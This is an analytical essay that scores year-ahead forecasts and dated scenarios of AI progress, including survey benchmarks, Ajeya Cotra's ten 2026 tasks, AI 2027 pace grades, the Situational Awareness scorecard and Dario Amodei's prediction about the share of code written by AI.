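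The OSWorld result is harder to interpret than the others. The test's maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of them depend on live web pages, so scores from the start and end of the year don't measure quite the same thing.

For the three risk-rating questions that have resolved, the average forecast was a 52% chance of "yes". All three resolved "yes", so the average forecast was 48 points too low. That gap could be due to chance, since all three would happen about one time in eight if the forecasts were right and the events independent. In May, the organisers also said in *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) that they would have to void one of the three questions, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, because OpenAI had redefined the category, but they later resolved it "yes".

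These questions concern one company, and Kalshi's prices lean toward yes on such questions. But companies are reluctant to announce that their products have become more dangerous, and several respondents thought OpenAI would avoid doing so. Similarly, traders on Manifold did not overprice events that the person concerned would rather avoid. Respondents also doubted, much as the biosecurity experts had, that models could give non-experts real help with biological weapons.

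The clearest overestimate was of public concern, where the forecast was about three times the true figure. In April 2025, a share of 2% would have put technology level with crime and education in Gallup's poll. Epoch AI suspects that many people chose a round number without thinking hard about it. Respondents misjudged how the public would react to AI, which is only weak evidence that they overrated the technology.

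About a third of respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true value. Between 70% and 87% of the benchmark ranges did contain it, which is close to the 80% expected of a calibrated group. Only 58% of the revenue ranges did, so respondents were too confident in their revenue forecasts, which were also too low.

### Old starting figures caused some of the misses

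The $4.7 billion starting figure for revenue was already out of date when respondents used it, because it combined OpenAI's annualised revenue from August 2024 with later figures for Anthropic and xAI. Epoch AI estimates that the total was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. The median forecast of $16 billion implied growth of 3.4 times, and the same growth from $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion. The old figure therefore accounts for roughly 40% of the forecast's $14 billion shortfall. Revenue actually grew about 4.8 times, so respondents would have underestimated growth with any starting figure.

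Some forecasters may have confused annualised revenue (December's revenue times 12) with revenue for the whole year, but this probably made little difference. Of the 33 people who explained their revenue forecasts, only two were clearly thinking of the whole year, and anyone who simply multiplied the starting figure would have reached the same answer under both definitions.

Cybench had the same problem. The organisers told respondents that the best score was 35%, not knowing that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model. Adding the expected 27-point gain to 45% gives 72%, which halves the 20-point miss.

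On SWE-Bench Verified, a starting figure that was too high may have caused the opposite error. In December 2024, halfway through the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model with a score of 71.7%. Some respondents started from that score and forecast higher ones. But Binksmith and colleagues did not count it, because o3 had five attempts at each problem and the survey's rules allowed one. The best score that counted was 62%.

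The o3 announcement also makes the FrontierMath forecast look better than it was. The median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among the roughly two-thirds who answered afterwards. The median of all the answers happened to fall within a point of the correct figure. The later group's error is partly understandable, because OpenAI had reported 24% for o3 from its own testing, while the best score Epoch AI later measured for the model was about 19%.

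### People with early and late dates for human-level AI scored alike

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected them later, but neither group was clearly more accurate. On the survey's accuracy scale, where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, the first group averaged −0.014 and the second 0.059. A difference that small could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.39).

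This weakens an argument from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario and helped to run the survey. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests that since the forecasts were about right on benchmarks, AI is "naively" on track for human-level machines in 2030, the respondents' median date. But people with later dates forecast the benchmarks just as well, so the 2025 results support those dates as much as they support 2030. Someone who thinks the tests leave out most of what makes a job difficult can expect scores to rise quickly and still expect human-level AI to take decades.

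Three of the group's staff published their results under their own names, and they finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. All three did worst on a coding or research benchmark where they had expected more progress than occurred. They did better than most on Cybench scores, which rose faster than the median forecast, and on public concern, which rose more slowly. People with a reputation for expecting very fast progress were among the most accurate respondents.

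### Ajeya Cotra's ten tasks

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, came third in the 2025 survey. In January 2026 she reviewed her answers on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She had overestimated scores on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, which she had forecast a week before o3 appeared. She had underestimated revenue, expecting $17 billion when the total was about $30.5 billion. She points out that forecasters are usually criticized for the opposite errors, underestimating test scores and overestimating usefulness.

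In the same post she named ten tasks for 2026. She gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do each of the five easier ones by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of the five harder ones. The verdicts below are hers from August, except the one on the mathematics paper, where later events have strengthened the case.

| Area | Task given 80% | Verdict | Task given 20% | Verdict |
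|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Met | Match a top player at the new card game Slay the Spire 2 | Not met |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not met |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video from one paragraph of instructions | Close, not yet shown | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not met |
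| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour story game as good as the worst ones on sale | Probably met | Make a ten-hour text adventure, or a story game, that beats or equals a favourite of hers | Not met |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 olympiad | Met | Write a paper fit for a leading journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science | Met in substance |

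The olympiad task was the easiest to judge. Several AI systems earned a perfect score of 42 in July, a year after every system had failed the hardest problem. One of Anthropic's models finished Pokémon Red in May after months of play, and a newer one finished Pokémon FireRed in June in about 50 hours.

According to Planned Obsolescence (2026), AI is nowhere near able to plan a wedding from start to finish. Many people would pay for a system that could, and Cotra is confident that she would have heard about the first such wedding. She suspects that agents lack the reliability and judgement for a project of that size. AI seems to have every skill needed to plan a birthday party, yet she could find no documented example, perhaps because setting up the agent would take more trouble and money than the party is worth. The two AI models that helped her with the grading gave different verdicts on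 the birthday party.

AI agents had also still not mastered Slay the Spire 2 in August. Agents with software built specially for the game won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty but none of 21 runs two levels higher.

For the mathematics paper, people told Cotra that AI agents could find proofs but couldn't explain them well enough to write the paper. She called the outcome ambiguous but thought AI had met the task in spirit. In September AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and Todd reports that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. A leading journal could still object to the quality of the writing, though it would have little reason to object to the mathematics.

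AI has come close to completing the film task. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) describes an AI short, *Thanksgiving Day*, that won a festival's public vote, but the cinema chain AMC then declined to show it because of a backlash. Cotra's condition is much stricter, since the film has to come from a single paragraph of instructions.

Her probabilities imply that AI should complete five of the ten tasks by the end of the year, four of the easier ones and one of the harder ones. It appears to have completed four so far, and the birthday party and the short video are still open. The final count will probably be between four and six, so her probabilities would be between 10 points too high and 10 points too low on average. Ten questions are too few to reveal a small bias.

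In August she nevertheless judged that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The number of completed tasks only weakly supports this. If each task was equally likely to be completed in any month, her January probabilities implied about 3.7 completed tasks by mid-August. By then AI had clearly completed two tasks and probably a third, and two more were debatable. She based her estimate on an overall impression of the five areas, and mathematics, where AI was far ahead of her forecast, raised it considerably. She rated logistics and video as roughly on schedule.

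Cotra adds that she chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and AI systems do disproportionately well on such tasks. So her 30% to 50% could overstate how fast AI was improving at messier work. But several people whose views she respects had told her in January that these forecasts were too optimistic.

### How forecasts for 2026 stand in December

The AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated their survey for 2026, with questions on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up people's work. It closed on January 25, and its questions come due on December 31. Traders on Manifold have bet on copies of some of its questions. Their odds give some idea of what interested people expected, though they are not the respondents' answers and traders could update them after the survey closed. Cotra's forecasts cover many of the same topics.

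| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon at 50% success | Cotra: 24 hours | About a working week by November |
| Doubling time of the time horizon | Manifold traders: about 3.9 months | About 3.6 months |
| FrontierMath | Cotra: about 80% | 94% by September |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Cotra: 169; Manifold traders: about 172 | 161 in August |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Cotra: $110 billion | OpenAI and Anthropic alone passed $100 billion by July |
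| Americans who name technology as the top problem | Cotra: 2% | No clear rise by August |

Cotra's time-horizon forecast looked too low within weeks. In January, when the best measured figure was just under five hours, she gave a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours by the end of the year. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. But the model had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least once. Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that she now expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

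That correction may have made the year-end forecast too high, after the previous forecast was far too low. If the November result means a time horizon of about 40 hours, the horizon would need more than another doubling to reach 100, which at the current rate takes nearly five months. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks since March.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also said that AI agents' coding had improved faster than the group had expected over the previous three to five months. Traders in Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* did better, with early-2026 odds that put the median doubling time at about 3.9 months, close to the 3.6 months that METR found in later work. The market will resolve on a line fitted to the year's record-setting models, so the official answer could differ.

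Longer-range forecasts of the same ability look much too slow. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. If the stricter 80% time horizon has grown at METR's November rate since May, it passed eight hours around October.

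A broader measure of ability has risen more slowly than people expected. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from several dozen benchmarks into one score. The leading model scored 154 in January. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives 161 for August and a growth rate of 15 points a year, which would put the index at about 167 by the end of December. That is slightly below Cotra's median. It is further below the March odds in Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, where the most likely range was 170 to 175. One strong model released since August could close either gap.

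Cotra had calculated that an index of 169 would correspond to a FrontierMath score of about 85%, and guessed that the real score would be a little lower. The score reached 94% while the index was probably still in the low 160s. AI's mathematical ability ran well ahead of its other abilities in 2026, so the year's forecasts underpredicted progress far more when judged by mathematics alone than when judged by the whole index.

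Revenue will probably exceed Cotra's median again, although it should fall within her range of $60 billion to $300 billion. Todd, by contrast, forecast $225 billion for the leading companies and thinks this could turn out too high. Public concern about AI may fall short of forecasts for a second year. The AI Futures Project calls this the largest error in *AI 2027*, but doubts that the poll question captures how much attention people now pay to AI. The scenario's other events have happened at 70% to 90% of the pace it predicted.

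### Why 33 hits out of 69 cannot show a lean

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has the longest public record of year-ahead predictions. Each edition ends with up to ten predictions, and the next edition grades them. State of AI Report (2026) lists 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 graded predictions made from 2018 to 2025. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits.

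The predictions carry no probabilities, so nobody can compute a lean from them. If the authors were 80% confident on average, they expected 55 hits and leaned toward yes by 32 points, but if they were only 30% confident, they leaned toward no by 18 points. They say that most of the predictions concern unlikely events and that they prefer to be "wrong in an informative way", which suggests that they were not very confident.

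Some of the predictions were that little would happen. Correct ones included the predictions that Nvidia would fail to complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm and that driverless cars would remain mostly a research project in 2019. A 2024 prediction that investment in humanoid robots would trail off was too low, as investment roughly doubled to $3 billion.

Nearly all the other misses were predicted changes that didn't happen in time, such as a drug discovered with machine learning succeeding in trials by 2019. A prediction that something will happen can fail only in this way, so these misses alone don't show overprediction. The record also omits changes the forecasters never thought of. Their nine predictions from 2022 include popular tools for generating audio, but not the chatbot boom that began when OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

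The grading is also fairly loose. One prediction from 2021 was that a small model would match the best accuracy on an image-recognition test with a tenth of the parameters. The authors counted it as a hit when a model with about a fifth of the parameters came within 1.4 percentage points. They gave partial credit to a prediction that opposition to data centres would sway American elections in November 2026, although they published the grade before anyone had voted. One of the nine predictions now open is just "AGI 2027", with no test of whether it has come true.

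The forecasters think their misses were more about timing than direction. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become part of the US-China trade war within a year. It didn't, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. In 2023 they expected someone to spend more than $1 billion on training a single model, and that also happened after the deadline. Anyone who planned around those two predictions would have been right to prepare, but would have had more time than they expected.

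## What dated scenarios of AI progress show

Each prediction in the State of AI Report can fail without affecting the others. A scenario links its predictions into a story in which each event leads to the next. The story is easy to follow, but it is hard to score because it describes a single path and usually has no probability attached.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known scenario, was published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over coding and then AI research. During 2027 the systems become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any person. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They call the result their best guess, but only one of many possible futures.

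### The likeliest path was faster than the authors' medians

When the scenario came out, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for human-level AI, but their median dates were later. A forecast's most likely year can come before its median. The forecaster in the first section's table, for example, gave 2029 more probability than any other year but had a median of 2030.

Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. Scott Alexander, a co-author, explained in *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which would mean about a one-in-five chance that events would move at least that quickly.

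Writing a scenario step by step also tends to make its events come too soon. Suppose a scenario has six steps, and each has a 60% chance of taking three months and a 40% chance of taking nine. A writer who always picks the more likely duration gets a scenario 18 months long. But the six steps take 32 months on average, and the chance of finishing in 18 is about 5%. Readers raised this problem in the comments on *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outsider's review of the first six months of the AI 2027 scenario. A member of the AI 2027 team replied that they had also tried to keep the whole path plausible, so they hadn't always picked the most likely event.

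### How to calculate a pace multiplier

Lifland and Kokotajlo grade the scenario with a pace multiplier, where 1 means that progress matches the scenario's pace and 0.5 means that it is half as fast. In its simplest version, the multiplier is the actual gain divided by the predicted gain. For SWE-Bench Verified, the test of software problems, the starting score was 72%, the prediction for mid-2025 was 85%, and the best actual score was 74.5%. The multiplier is therefore 2.5 points divided by 13, or 0.19.

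A single indicator can give very different results depending on when someone checks it. By the end of 2025, the best score on the benchmark was 80.9%, a gain of 8.9 points in about nine months. At the predicted pace of 13 points in four months, from April to August, that gain would have taken 2.7 months, so actual progress was about 0.30 times as fast as predicted. Respondents to the AI Digest survey also overestimated scores on this benchmark.

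The result also depends on which scores are compared. *Checking in on AI-2027* used a score of 82% from late September, which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached with several parallel attempts at each problem, and concluded that the prediction was only weeks late. A commenter replied that, with a starting score measured in the same way, the scenario implied a gain of 15 points in five months, while the real gain was 12 points in six. That is two points a month instead of three, or 0.67 times the predicted pace.

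### The February 2026 grading

Using results up to the end of 2025, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, though this varied widely by category.

| Category | In the scenario | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Well behind |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Two versions of the predicted path | Continued fast growth | 1.04 or 0.66 |
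| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | Behind |
| Speed-up of AI research by AI | Rising to 1.9 times by the end of 2026 | Far lower than predicted for 2025 | Well behind |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly as predicted, except perhaps the largest training run | Near pace |

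The time horizon has two results because the original graph contained an error. Actual progress moved at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph. To judge whether published forecasts ran too fast, 0.66 is the right figure, because readers saw the faulty graph. The 1.04 figure is more useful for deciding whether to trust the model.

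The research speed-up had the worst grade, about 17% of the predicted pace, partly because the AI Futures Project later lowered its estimate of the starting value. It did so after the scenario came out, when a randomised trial by METR found that experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. Suppose the project had first put the speed-up at 1.2 times in April and predicted 1.4 by December, then decided that the true figures were 1.0 and 1.2. The speed-up would have grown by as much as predicted, but the gain measured from the original starting value would be zero. In the discussion below the grading, the project called its own treatment of this indicator arguably too harsh. But the original starting value was also a mistake, and anyone who planned around it expected more help from AI than researchers were getting.

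Most of the qualitative predictions in AI 2027 held up. AI agents arrived and were often unreliable, and coding agents worked more independently than before. However, AI 2027 gave OpenBrain, its fictional leading AI company, a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, and the scenario's authors now estimate the real lead at no more than two months.

### Averaging the same results differently gives 58% to 84%

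The 65% comes from averages over categories, which ranged from 58% to 66% depending on the method. The individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was growing nearly as fast as in the scenario, so they pull the mean and median up.

Suppose the seven computing predictions each had a pace of 1.0, and the other eight, two in each of four categories, each had a pace of 0.55. The average over all 15 predictions would be 0.76, but the average over the five categories would be 0.64. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the average over categories because their main uncertainty is about how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power. That is a sensible reason, but another scorer could reasonably choose the other average, so the 65% figure is less precise than it looks.

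### The August regrading

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. Some of the increase probably came from a change in method. The group dropped its oldest predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had been among the slowest. It also dropped the computing predictions for late 2025, left out the prediction for China's leading AI company because it lacked data, and graded the research speed-up from public models separately from that of internal models.

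Some of the increase was real. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion in annualised revenue by July, so the larger had at least $50 billion. The scenario has the leading company at $55 billion in 2026. The largest numerical miss was on public concern about AI, which arguably shouldn't count toward a pace multiplier because AI doesn't improve faster when more people worry about it.

The AI Futures Project judged the scenario's section on early 2026, about automated coding, "very on-point", but called the one on mid-2026 "more of a miss". In the mid-2026 section, China's government merges the country's AI projects and prioritizes acquiring computing power. The AI Futures Project thinks it would probably have heard if this had happened. In the same section, OpenBrain has security good enough to stop major criminal groups and disgruntled employees, a standard the AI Futures Project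 doubts Anthropic and OpenAI meet. The scenario was more accurate about the gap between Chinese and American models, which was about six months in the story and about seven in reality.

These failures show that some parts of a scenario can be wrong even when others are right. The Chinese government's decisions don't follow from benchmark scores, and a merger that hasn't happened can't be measured as a fraction of the predicted speed.

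### Do the grades show overprediction?

If a scenario is faster than its authors' median forecasts, they should expect reality to fall behind it, so a multiplier below 1 doesn't show that they expected too much. It is better to compare actual progress with the pace their medians implied.

The scenario reaches automated coding at the start of 2027, which its authors count as 1.75 years after publication. Someone with a median of mid-2028 expected it to take 3.25 years, which implies 1.75/3.25, or 54%, of the scenario's pace. Kokotajlo held roughly this view at publication, although his median was for the rapid self-improvement that follows automated coding. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, a similar but slightly stronger milestone, was 2030, which implies a pace of 33% if it means the middle of the year. The authors' overall grades for actual progress were higher than either figure,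 at 65% in February and 70% to 90% in August. So the scenario overpredicted the pace of progress, while the two medians, if anything, look too slow. This comparison assumes a steady pace, but a forecaster could have expected two fast years followed by a long delay.

The authors also graded themselves, so they could have been generous. They seem to have shown little generosity in February, when they chose the less flattering average and kept the harsh grade for the research speed-up. The outside reviewer judged the scenario more favorably than they did. The August changes are more open to suspicion because they removed old misses, though the authors listed the changes and published a spreadsheet of their estimates.

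### What a slower pace does to the end date

To turn a multiplier into a date, the AI Futures Project stretches the time since publication. For a pace of 75%, its calculation is

(2027 − 2025.25) × (1/0.75) + 2025.25 = 2027.58

where 2025.25 stands for the start of April 2025. The milestone is Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The table applies the same formula to other paces and to superintelligence, which the scenario reaches at the end of 2027.

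| Pace | Automated Coder | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the scenario) | Start of 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 58% | April 2028 | December 2029 |

By this calculation, even the lowest overall grade implies a delay of only two years in reaching superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo also allowed for slower growth in computing power and research staff, which moved their February range for the whole transition from between late 2027 and mid-2029 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

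The scenario mostly continues existing trends through 2025 and 2026, and then AI begins to drive its own improvement. The formula is weak because it applies a pace measured in the first period to the second. One sceptic in the discussion of *Checking in on AI-2027* expected much the same technical progress as the scenario until the start of 2027, so good grades for the earlier predictions can't settle the disagreement about what happens afterwards. Another reader pointed out that small delays might compound if each advance depends on help from the previous one.

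Kokotajlo and Lifland also allow for much longer delays than the formula implies. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder as November 2027, with a 10% chance of a date after April 2030, and Lifland's as January 2030, with a 10% chance of a date after October 2070. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The multiplier does imply a delay of "months, not decades", but Lifland thought a delay of decades was quite possible.

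### In November, one indicator moved ahead of the scenario

The latest check covers only the speed-up of AI research, the indicator that got the worst grade in February. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators with unusual access to Anthropic estimated that it was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. They would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times that rate, and they guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

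Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). By their calculation, that is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The 1.7 covers AI progress as a whole, so it can't be compared directly with the 1.9 that the scenario reaches by the end of 2026, which is for software research alone.

The forecasters had not expected a speed-up this large. Less than three months earlier, their model's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of one by November at less than 4%. Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher, one that a company would prefer to the world's best human researchers, would arrive before 2029. The whole team now thinks one will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

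That is a big revision to base mainly on one report about one company. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Tadepalli (2026) at first largely accepted the findings, but now thinks that people are revising their forecasts too quickly (*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*). One reason is that extra computing power for experiments probably explains part of the acceleration. If so, AI's share is smaller and the five-month lead shrinks or disappears. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of the revision but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% (*Quickly, There's No Time*).

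Progress looks slower when measured by time horizons. On a central path at the scenario's speed, the time horizon at 80% success reaches about 120 hours, or three working weeks, by the end of 2026. The rough estimate from METR's growth rate was 12 hours in early December, about a year behind at that rate. AI could therefore be ahead of the scenario in speeding up research at one company but well behind it on the length of tasks it completes reliably.

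### Scorecards for "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the long essay "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. It argues from trends more than it tells a story, but it also lays out a dated path, on which AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. A scorecard from mid-2026 gave these verdicts at the two-year mark:

| Prediction | Evidence at the time | Verdict |
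|---|---|---|
| Models outpace college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026 | About 83% on a test of professional tasks | On track |
| Computing power and better algorithms each bring roughly threefold gains a year | An audit in 2025 found the pace roughly right | On track |
| Investment accelerates toward a trillion dollars | Spending ran ahead of the projections | On track |
| Freely available models fade, leaving the US with a lasting lead | The best were three to six months behind | Wrong |
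| AI does the work of an AI researcher by 2027 | Strong coding, but no complete research project without people | Open |
| The US government starts its own project to build human-level AI by 2027 or 2028 | Growing involvement, but no project | Open |
| AI rapidly improves itself between 2027 and 2029 | None yet | Too early |
| Superintelligence gives one side a decisive advantage in the 2030s | None yet | Too early |

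"On track" is a looser standard than a "yes" resolution, since a high score on a test of professional tasks doesn't show that models outpace graduates in an office. The "wrong" verdict also depends on interpretation. Companies did keep their very best models private, which fits a narrow reading of the prediction, but the essay's case for treating AI methods as state secrets needs a lead that lasts. The scorecard did at least state in advance that a gap of more than about 18 months for two generations of models in a row would reopen the verdict.

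Some judgements are already out of date. In mid-2026, AI revenue looked well short of the essay's figure of about $100 billion a year, since even a generous count in March had put it near $60 billion. But by July, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had passed the essay's figure. METR's guess in November that AI caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic also makes the scorecard's doubts about AI's ability to do research look weaker. Aschenbrenner called the 2027 date "strikingly plausible", which can't be scored as a probability.

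## What the predictions of AI company leaders show

People in the AI industry often talk about dates the way Aschenbrenner did, and the habit is older than the industry. In 1957 Herbert Simon gave a talk, written with his fellow AI pioneer Allen Newell and published in a journal in early 1958. Conversable Economist (2020) quotes the talk's four predictions for the next ten years: a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it; a computer would prove an important new theorem; a computer would write music that critics admired; and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about such programs.

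IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, so the chess prediction took 40 years instead of ten. Crocker (1997) thought even that date was too early, arguing on a mailing list that October that IBM had tuned Deep Blue to beat Kasparov and that it would probably have lost in the preliminary rounds of a real championship. The theorem prediction took 69 years if AI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem is the first theorem that counts, though a more lenient judge could pick an earlier computer proof.

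In an email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. A useful score of the chess prediction has to record both the deadline and the outcome. He and Newell were plainly wrong about the deadline, but they were right that a computer would eventually do what they predicted, and they said so when the best programs could do little more than follow the rules.

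### Fix the test before looking at the outcome

An analyst scoring a public statement needs its exact words, date, deadline and any hedge, plus a test of whether it came true. The analyst should write down the test before looking at the outcome, because many loosely worded statements came true on one reading but not on another.

Reports of a prediction often change its wording. On March 10, 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, about when AI would write 90% of code. He said "I think we'll be there in three to six months" and added that in twelve months "we may be" in a world where AI writes essentially all of it, according to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). A picture caption in Fortune (2025) that week reported him as saying that AI would be writing all code by the same time next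 year. The caption left out "may", which turned a possibility into a firm prediction.

Turning a hedge into a probability is partly guesswork. "May" and "could" fit a 10% chance as well as a 60% chance, so nobody can prove such a statement wrong. "Likely", "probably" and "I think" commit the speaker to more than 50%. Ryan Greenblatt, who scored Amodei's prediction in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, assumed a median in the middle of the window, at about four and a half months, and so read the statement as roughly a 65% chance within six months.

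A bet gives better information about what a forecaster believes than a hedged prediction does. Tamay Besiroglu, who co-founded an AI company, bet the mathematician Daniel Litt that within five years AI would produce number theory papers good enough for a top journal, at a cost of $100,000 or less per paper. The list *2025 in AI predictions* gives the odds as 3 to 1 in Besiroglu's favour. At those odds he breaks even if his chance of winning is 25%, so presumably he thought the chance was higher and Litt thought it was lower.

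The test usually causes the most trouble. "The code" in Amodei's statement could mean the code that Anthropic's staff merge into shared codebases. It could also include scripts run once and thrown away, or all the code that professional programmers write anywhere. Greenblatt scored merged code at Anthropic, which he called a charitable interpretation. He chose this test seven months after the prediction, when he already had a good idea of the results. But he gave his reasons, and merged code is close to what people normally mean by how much a programmer has written. If two readings are reasonable, an analyst should score both.

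In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg guessed that AI would write most of the code for Meta's coding-agent projects within 12 to 18 months. Outsiders can't score that forecast unless Meta measures AI's share of the code and publishes the figure.

### Claude wrote 90% of Anthropic's code about a year late

Amodei's outer deadline was September 10, 2025. These are the best figures for the share of Anthropic's code that its model Claude wrote:

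| Date | Share | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Before late February 2025 | Low single digits | Anthropic |
| October 2025 | About 50% | Greenblatt's estimate |
| May 2026 | More than 80% | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | More than 90% | Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing |

The first and third figures are from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), and the last is from Montoro's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). The May figure was presumably below 90%, or Anthropic would have given the larger number. If so, Anthropic passed 90% between 14 and 18 months after Amodei spoke, eight to 12 months after the latest date he had predicted. Greenblatt had expected it to take nine to 15 months, so even his correction was barely long enough.

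Amodei was slow to concede that his prediction had been wrong. In September 2025 he put the share at "70, 80, 90%". In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that this applied to many teams but not all. Greenblatt believed that only a minority of teams had reached 90%.

The prediction was off by about 40 percentage points at the deadline. A forecast of no change from February would have been off by slightly more. Amodei correctly predicted that programming at his company would soon change very quickly, but he expected it to change faster than it did.

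For programmers in general, he was much further off. In April 2025, Microsoft's chief executive put AI's share of the company's code at about 30% (Fortune, 2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* cites a survey of 1,129 senior developers from the third quarter of 2025, when the deadline passed. About 48% of them said that AI had helped with between 10% and 50% of their code, and the average for that group was 23.5%. The main exceptions were young companies. According to the head of the investment firm Y Combinator, AI tools had written at least 95% of the code at about a quarter of the start-ups it backed that winter. Microsoft's chief technology officer allowed more time, predicting that AI would generate 95% of all code within five years.

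The share of code is a weak measure of AI's contribution even when the count is right. Anthropic also reports in its prospectus that the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If engineers had kept writing as much by hand as in 2024 and Claude had added everything else, Claude's share would be 44/45, or about 98%, without replacing any human work. METR (2026) gave reasons in July to expect much of the extra code to be worth less. AI may use more lines to do the same job, and it makes low-stakes code so easy to produce that people create a lot they would never have written before. Anthropic also doesn't define a contribution in the prospectus. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reported Anthropic's own estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work.

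### OpenAI was early on agents, on time with its intern and late on discoveries

In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a blog post, *Reflections* (Altman, 2025), that "we may see" the first AI agents "join the workforce" that year and materially change the output of companies. A year later, in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, Newport treated this as a bold prediction that had failed. He also quoted OpenAI's chief product officer, who had given booking hotel rooms and filling out paperwork as examples of what agents would do that year.

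Altman's statement can't be false because he used the word "may", but we can check whether the event happened. If AI was writing half of Anthropic's merged code by October, agents had materially changed the output of at least one company. In June, Altman (2025) had already written in *The Gentle Singularity* that agents capable of "real cognitive work" had arrived, with programming as his example. There was much less evidence of agents doing the errands that the product officer described. As late as August 2026, Cotra couldn't find a documented case of AI organising a child's birthday party.

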